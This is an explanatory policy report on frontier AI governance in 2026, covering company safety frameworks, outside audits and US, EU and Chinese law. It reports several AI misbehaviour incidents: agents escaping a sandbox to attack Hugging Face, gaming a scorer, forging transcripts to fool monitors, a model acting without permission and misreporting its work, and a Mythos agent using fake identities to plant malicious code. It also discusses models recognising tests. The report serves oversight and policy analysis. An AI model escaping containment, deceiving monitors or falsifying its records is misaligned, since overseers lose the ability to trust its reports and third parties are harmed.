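OpenAI made most of these changes after an incident that its framework had missed. Its agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, when they escaped their sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR later investigated and estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

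Developers run evaluations to learn which safeguards a model needs, but in this case the evaluation caused the harm. OpenAI's framework calls for protection against misaligned behaviour when a model rated High is used internally at large scale. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

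Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards already protecting its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, it could have prevented the attack by applying them to its own test. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. When it replayed the attack with the new system switched on, already knowing what to look for, the first alarm came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

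Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* that two employees emailed executives months before the attack to say that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes such concerns seriously and recognises that it needs to move faster on security. A longer version of the report, published by DT Next under the same title, adds that Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models also escaped test environments and attacked other systems.

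### Pauses, and a pledge withdrawn

OpenAI stopped or delayed work at least six times between July and September. One pause was unrelated to Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's tests had missed and that appeared only when staff began using a model built for long tasks.

| When in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Reason | What happened next |
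|---|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Staff use of a model built for long tasks | New kinds of failure during use | Limited access returned after new tests and monitoring |
| After the July attack | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models | To strengthen isolation and monitoring | Resumed after two weeks |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | To set stricter safety and security requirements | Restarted once these were in place |
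| From 7 August | Work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | A possible Critical rating | Resumed piece by piece |
| After 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | Resumed after 11 days |
| Late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and acting without permission | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

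IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* gives the length of the September pause. The model had found a mistake in the network settings and used it to get limited internet access. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. In July, OpenAI had needed a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents. OpenAI has since built a control that stops a research run's output within 35 seconds of an order.

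GPT-6.1 Astra failed for a different reason. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking the user, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Altman called the decision a normal part of business, since users would not have liked the model. Safety and commercial interest both favored the decision, so the case reveals little about what OpenAI would do if they conflicted.

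Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment for cases in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a competitor. The company now publishes safety goals and regular risk reports instead. The condition reflects the collective action problem among rival developers, but it removes the commitment when competition is closest and the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

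OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a similar exception, which allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions make the exception harder to use quietly, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

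Critics see version 3.0 of the policy as a serious mark against Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi recounts an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed it among the company's failings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by listing sacrifices the company had made, including strict biological filters and a delay to Mythos. The policy still has some effect. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, Anthropic announced in November that it had activated part of the policy, shortly before the company's planned stock-market listing.

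### Do self-imposed standards work?

Defenders of self-regulation can argue that it has cost OpenAI money. The company wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost". Its cyber threshold worked as intended, since internal tests triggered it before release and OpenAI then delayed and restricted a flagship product. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. The quicker response in September suggests that the standards also improved with experience. They were rewritten three times in four months, which a legislature would have struggled to do.

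The first argument against these standards is that, in most of the cases in the table, OpenAI stopped after something had gone wrong. Only the August restrictions on Astra followed from a capability threshold, and they came less than three weeks after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, when any company would have been cautious. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of its results on tests of honesty and obedience, for which the 2025 framework sets no threshold. And when a written commitment looked likely to become expensive, Anthropic rewrote it.

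People who ran these systems have also lost confidence in them. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and in October blamed the company's culture of rushing from one launch to the next. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he wants laboratories to run more like nuclear plants, with backup systems that catch human errors. The same month, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who warned in an open letter that their firing could discourage others from speaking up. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says that they broke rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. Outsiders can't settle that dispute, but a veto or a written dissent is only useful if staff feel safe using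 it.

The critics have the stronger argument about prevention. The July attack exploited a gap that employees had already pointed out, and the company closed it only after the attack. The defenders are right that these standards now affect what OpenAI trains and sells, at least for weeks at a time.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. OpenAI now complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Pachocki's proposed limit would apply to the whole industry, but *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) points out that the proposal does not specify which safety milestone would lift the limit or who would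 verify that it had been met. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. This would make it harder for one company to rewrite a rule alone, though all three could still agree to relax it.

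## Outside checks on developers

A company that writes its own safety standard usually also decides whether it has met that standard, so others have to trust its judgment. Outsiders can replace some of that trust with evidence, but how much depends on the terms of access the company sets.

### Self-assessment, commissioned testing and audit

In a self-assessment, a developer examines its own models and practices and reports the result. Its staff know the systems best and can look at everything, but readers can't tell what the company left out.

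In commissioned testing, the developer invites outsiders to examine something it has chosen, such as a model's hacking ability. They can show that a model did something in a particular set-up, or that a safeguard has a hole, but they can't show that the model would never misbehave in other set-ups.

In an independent audit, the auditor checks whether a developer meets a stated standard and decides what evidence is needed. The audit can show that a company keeps its promises, but a company that promises little can still pass.

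Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows why it helps to have an outsider read a developer's private analysis. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public statement may have been accurate, but it sounded more certain than the private analysis justified.

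### What an auditor needs

An auditor who can use only the public service can learn how a model responds to customers. Access to the weights also lets the auditor study the model's internal workings and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. To check whether the company does what it claims, the auditor needs its internal records.

The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. They could not have found it by chatting with a public model. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have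 not verified this.

Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to many interacting agents. "It's a mess," she said. The work also takes time. METR's study of how quickly Anthropic is improving its models took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

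**Independence.** An auditor should not gain from a favourable result. For example, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

AI auditors mostly have no standard to check a developer against except the developer's own framework, which the developer can rewrite, whereas accountants can compare a company's books with accounting rules. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, doesn't fill this gap because it covers the conditions under which evaluators work.

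In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Readers have to take much of this on trust because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check but argued that the details would help rivals go faster too.

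His argument has some merit, since publication could increase the risk METR was studying. But it would also justify withholding the information a company would want to hide for commercial reasons. A reasonable compromise is for the auditor to state what it had to leave out and whether that affected its conclusions, as METR did here. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, by contrast, METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page private report, published only a broad summary and had no right to disclose redactions.

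Developers also want time to fix a problem before the public hears of it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, lists this as one of OpenAI's principles. A delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, but harder to justify for a finding about the company's conduct.

### What outsiders found in 2026

The most detailed outside report on a misalignment incident is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the July attack on Hugging Face. They spent six days at OpenAI for METR and analysed more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

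OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found each other through a shared store of software packages and turned it into a message board. Many had received hacking tasks that a mistake had made impossible, and they worked together to find ways to fool the program that would score them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

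The agents also expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. These attempts were small experiments and easy to spot, but they matter because investigators rely on transcripts to find out what happened, and a skilful enough forgery might leave no trace.

The investigation also shows why access matters. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in, so they revealed little about agents that used the message board but did not attack. After the investigators pointed this out, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The investigators then traced a random sample of 100 messages to their authors and estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on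 the board.

The three-person team could not read all this material, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose errors it sometimes took a while to catch. The agreed scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were effective. The report therefore provides good evidence about what the agents it investigated did, but much less about the company.

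In the other case, a government tester, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), carried out 122 runs of hacking exercises with seven models in July 2026. It gave the models live internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, spread over 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

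Nine runs out of 43, or about a fifth, is not a reliable estimate of the model's rate of misbehaviour. One agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used, so the runs influenced each other. Some prompts also wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had what they needed.

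AISI's own precautions were inadequate too. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It stopped every run within an hour. It has since promised to monitor tests as they run and to limit their internet access more tightly, and it plans to have METR review the incident. Outside testing of dangerous abilities can endanger the public, so testers need safeguards as much as developers do.

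### When a model recognises a test

A test is useful only if the model behaves in it roughly as it would elsewhere. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. The testers will see misbehaviour in 0.5% of their tests, a tenth of the true rate, and running more tests will not correct the error. Training that rewards good behaviour in test-like situations could cause this even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone.

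The error can also go in the opposite direction. AISI could not determine when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional. A model that thinks its victims are characters in an exercise may do things to them that it would refuse to do to real people.

A model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Auditors can reduce this problem by examining records of ordinary work, where the model has less reason to suspect one. They can also read its raw reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, although a model may not write down everything that influences it. Both methods require access that only the developer can give.

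### The arrangements on offer

State legislators have proposed several ways to make outside checks depend less on developers' goodwill. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would give developers a defence against some lawsuits. California's AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with the state and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct.

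An annual audit is slow for this industry. OpenAI gave its Critical cybersecurity rating to three models between September and November 2026. Auditors working on a yearly schedule would do better to examine how the company makes such decisions than to try to assess each model as it comes out.

The companies' voluntary promises took effect sooner. In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI pledged to embed evaluators with access like an employee's. On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. They promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Because of the words "or evaluator", a company can keep this promise by commissioning tests, without ever having an audit. CNBC's *AIs quiet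 safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) pointed out that it also remained unclear who would pay the outsiders, how much they could see and whom they would report to.

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. OpenAI announced its programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, and the terms vary between its four assessors.

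| Outside party | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, with the exceptions above | Its findings, subject to narrow redactions that it may dispute in public |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour, over four months | Its findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
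| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts, over six weeks | Its findings on released models, subject to redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Its findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |

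Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint about the whole programme in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She notes that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI described METR's assessment as less expansive than METR had proposed.

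The restriction on Transluce's results for internal-only models is the most worrying. The Hugging Face attack mainly involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the public would not hear from Transluce about a similar model. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, which provides some oversight, but the committee is part of the organisation under examination.

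By early December, METR was working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's programme was just starting. Transluce's six weeks run into January. McCandlish says METR's November study of Anthropic began well before the pledges, so it did not result from them. The accord's main visible effect is at OpenAI, which cites its commitments under it as a reason for the assessments, according to ITPro. None of these arrangements is yet an audit against a standard written by someone other than the developer.

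### Auditors who depend on their clients

Critics doubt that an auditor will be strict with the company that pays it, and cases from finance offer some support. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. Andersen approved accounts that concealed large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later failed, and the banks selling the securities paid for the ratings. Auditors have a reason to be lenient even without bribes, because a client can leave a strict auditor for a lenient one.

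Client-paid audits still have some value. Investors rely on them every day, and an auditor with a bad reputation loses business, as Arthur Andersen did when it collapsed. But reputation disciplines auditors only if their mistakes come to light. A company's hidden debts eventually fall due, whereas a weak AI safeguard may go unnoticed until it is needed. AI auditors also have only a few possible clients, so they have more reason to avoid offending any of them.

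After Enron, the US Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. In an open letter, a group of AI evaluators has called for a similar separation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. The letter's signatories oppose this kind of relationship.

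METR and Transluce take no fee from the companies they examine, but they accept free computing, about $400,000 worth for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They also still need developers to invite them back. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but admit that they worried about discouraging companies from bringing in investigators and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They deserve credit for disclosing this, which also shows that refusing a client's money isn't enough to make an evaluator independent.

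A stronger remedy is to stop clients from choosing their own auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. A regulator could assign AI auditors in the same way and pay them from a levy on developers. However, it would have few competent evaluators to choose from, and a model's safety is harder to measure than pollution. If developers could choose among certifiers under SB 813, the most lenient one would attract the most business.

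### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Incident reporting rules are another check, and they don't require an auditor. They set a common definition of an incident and a deadline for developers to report one to an authority. The authority can then look for patterns across companies and warn other developers. California's SB 53, for instance, requires reports of critical safety incidents.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. California's lawsuit alleges 80 incidents of loss of control at OpenAI. Nobody can tell from these counts whether the problem is growing, because they use different definitions and neither comes from systematic reporting. METR wants companies to track incidents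 routinely and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

When incident reporting is voluntary, honest companies are at a disadvantage because the company that reports the most looks the most dangerous. A legal duty to report removes some of that disadvantage but gives companies a reason to define incidents narrowly. Aviation regulators deal with this partly by protecting people who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. Companies still can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

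Whistleblower protection helps when staff know about a problem that the company won't report. It forbids retaliation, overrides confidentiality agreements that would stop staff from going to the authorities, and gives them a place to report problems. Ordinary whistleblower laws often protect only people who report illegal conduct, but a dangerous AI training run may be legal. SB 53 therefore also protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger.

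Auditors benefit from this protection too, because they learn a lot from staff. Two of the safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote in a post, which CNBC quoted, that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Apollo's agreement could add to that fear. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an employee with a complaint about management may not want management to know about the meeting.

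## National and regional law

How much a law changes developers' behavior depends on its requirements, which range from publishing a document to giving up an activity altogether.

| Degree of compulsion | What the law does | Example in force, early December 2026 | US proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Makes a company publish information or report it to officials | California's AB 2013, on summaries of training data | Utah's HB 286, which died but whose sponsor plans to revive it |
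| Required safeguards | Makes a company take measures that reduce risk | The EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk | FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for safety frameworks |
| Liability | Lets people who suffer harm claim compensation | California's AB 316, on harm done by autonomous AI | AI Agent Accountability Act; CLAIM Act |
| Licensing | Forbids an activity until an authority permits it | China's rules for public chatbots, in practice | National AI Charter Act, so far only an outline |
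| Emergency orders | Lets an official restrict or halt a dangerous system | The European Commission's power to have a model withdrawn | FRONTIER Act; AI Kill Switch Act |
| Prohibition | Forbids an activity to everyone | The EU AI Act's ban on some uses, such as social scoring | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |

The order is approximate. A large damages award can hurt a company more than a mild safeguard rule, and most laws combine several degrees.

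Liability rules let a developer choose its precautions but make it pay if they fail. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company from arguing that nobody is to blame for damage by an AI agent because the software acted by itself, though a claimant must still prove the rest of the case. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective software, including AI, without proof of carelessness. It covers products sold after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two American bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let victims of hacking sue the developers and operators of AI agents.

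### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. There are some exemptions for open models. A provider whose model poses systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, test the model (including with deliberate attacks), report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders.

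The Act leaves open what counts as enough testing or a small enough risk. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. A company that signs it must write a safety framework that covers at least weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, the company must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

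Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, though it still has to obey the Act. Signatories decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, as they do in their own frameworks, but they now have to defend that decision to a regulator.

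For the first year nobody could enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through experts it appoints, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

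### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

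SB 53 makes a company's own safety framework enforceable, because the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company breaks it. The law sets no minimum level of safety. A company can also rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns in less than half an hour.

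New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a performance standard that would have left courts to decide what was reasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought most of the text into line with California's SB 53. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and higher penalties for repeat violations, up to $3 million. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, whereas California gave this work to existing agencies.

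### China's rules

China regulates AI mainly through rules for services offered to its public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values", respect intellectual property and deal with illegal content. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. This process is formally a filing, but it works as a licence because a company cannot launch a public chatbot until the authorities accept the filing.

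A Chinese technical standard from 2024 specifies how providers test their models. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those that it should answer. Western frontier laws contain no numerical performance standards of this kind. But the 31 risks that the standard lists mostly concern content, such as subversion, discrimination and infringement of privacy, so a model could pass while being very good at breaking into computers. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, discusses loss of control but isn't binding.

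The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. China's pre-release check, aimed mostly at political control, is the strictest of any country covered here, but it does not apply to a laboratory's private use of its strongest model.

### The federal bills in the United States

The US Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier models, so the executive branch relies on cooperation from companies. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities up to 30 days before wider release, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website.

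The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes duties that increase with a developer's size. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements and undergo an annual audit. The very largest would have to hire a licensed verification organisation with access to unredacted records at any time.

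That organisation would judge whether the developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is odd because a company that expects its model to cure diseases could justify more danger than one selling a better search engine, even if the people in danger are not the ones who would be cured. The developer would also probably supply the forecasts of the benefits.

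Under the bill's emergency power, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. The penalty for defying an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds.

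The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a similar power, but only after an incident has happened. The FRONTIER Act would let officials act before anyone is hurt, provided they can show that a catastrophe is close. The Kill Switch Act doesn't require that forecast, and the incident can be much smaller than a catastrophe. Ten deaths, $100 million of damage, or a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system would be enough.

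A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would require companies to be able to cut off users and shut a model down. The department would also consider less drastic steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version, since an abrupt shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. A company could ask for reconsideration of an order within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the department did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused.

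Anthropic has proposed a more cautious procedure. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that under the company's draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington to halt it. This protects a company from an official who wants to punish it for political reasons, but it also takes time, perhaps a lot if the evidence is technical and the company contests it. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in how hard it is to block a model, since the rule would apply to its own. The FRONTIER Act's provisional order, which the developer can challenge afterwards, is a better fit for a danger that unfolds within hours.

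The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the strictest of the bills. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 23 September (S. 5493), and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day (H.R. 10538). According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would bar anyone from training or fine-tuning a system above 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

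*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence more broadly than usual, including systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Crowell & Moring list further criteria in the bill, including the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured systems without permission. Depending on how a regulator combined these criteria, the ban could cover models that companies already sell. The pause has no end date, so a Congress that refused to fund the new department could prolong it indefinitely.

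### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

Through preemption, Congress can displace state laws on a subject. Federal law can be a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more, or a floor, which lets them add stricter rules.

Federal attempts to limit state AI laws have mostly failed so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force at the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to override state law. But federal pressure can work without that authority. Colorado replaced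 its 2024 AI law with a milder one before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original. Broadband Breakfast also reports that Utah's HB 286 had cleared a House committee without dissent when the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill then died in the state senate.

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling this a "generational mistake". In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal scholar Charlie Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet, but thought its preemption made it harmful overall.

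The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, is narrower. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office says the clause targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But because the clause says "new", whether it covers laws that states have already passed could be disputed.

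On 19 November Trahan released a revised outline that changes the federal standard from a maximum to a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She had not published the full text by the end of November.

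Industry wants a federal ceiling on state AI rules because complying with many different laws is costly. According to the trade group CCIA, states enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, and preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption the group assumes. Matt Schruers, who heads the group, gave a better example at a debate, saying that some states require websites to check users' ages but restrict the data they would need to do it (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

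This is a real problem for online services but a weak argument about frontier safety. Few of those 131 laws concern catastrophic risk, and the main ones that do are similar. A company that reports incidents within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's usual 15-day deadline. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican behind HB 286, said in the same debate that catastrophic risks which cross state lines are a federal matter, but he opposed a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". A federal floor would answer his objection. It would also require courts to decide, for example, whether a state law with a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident is more protective than the federal one.

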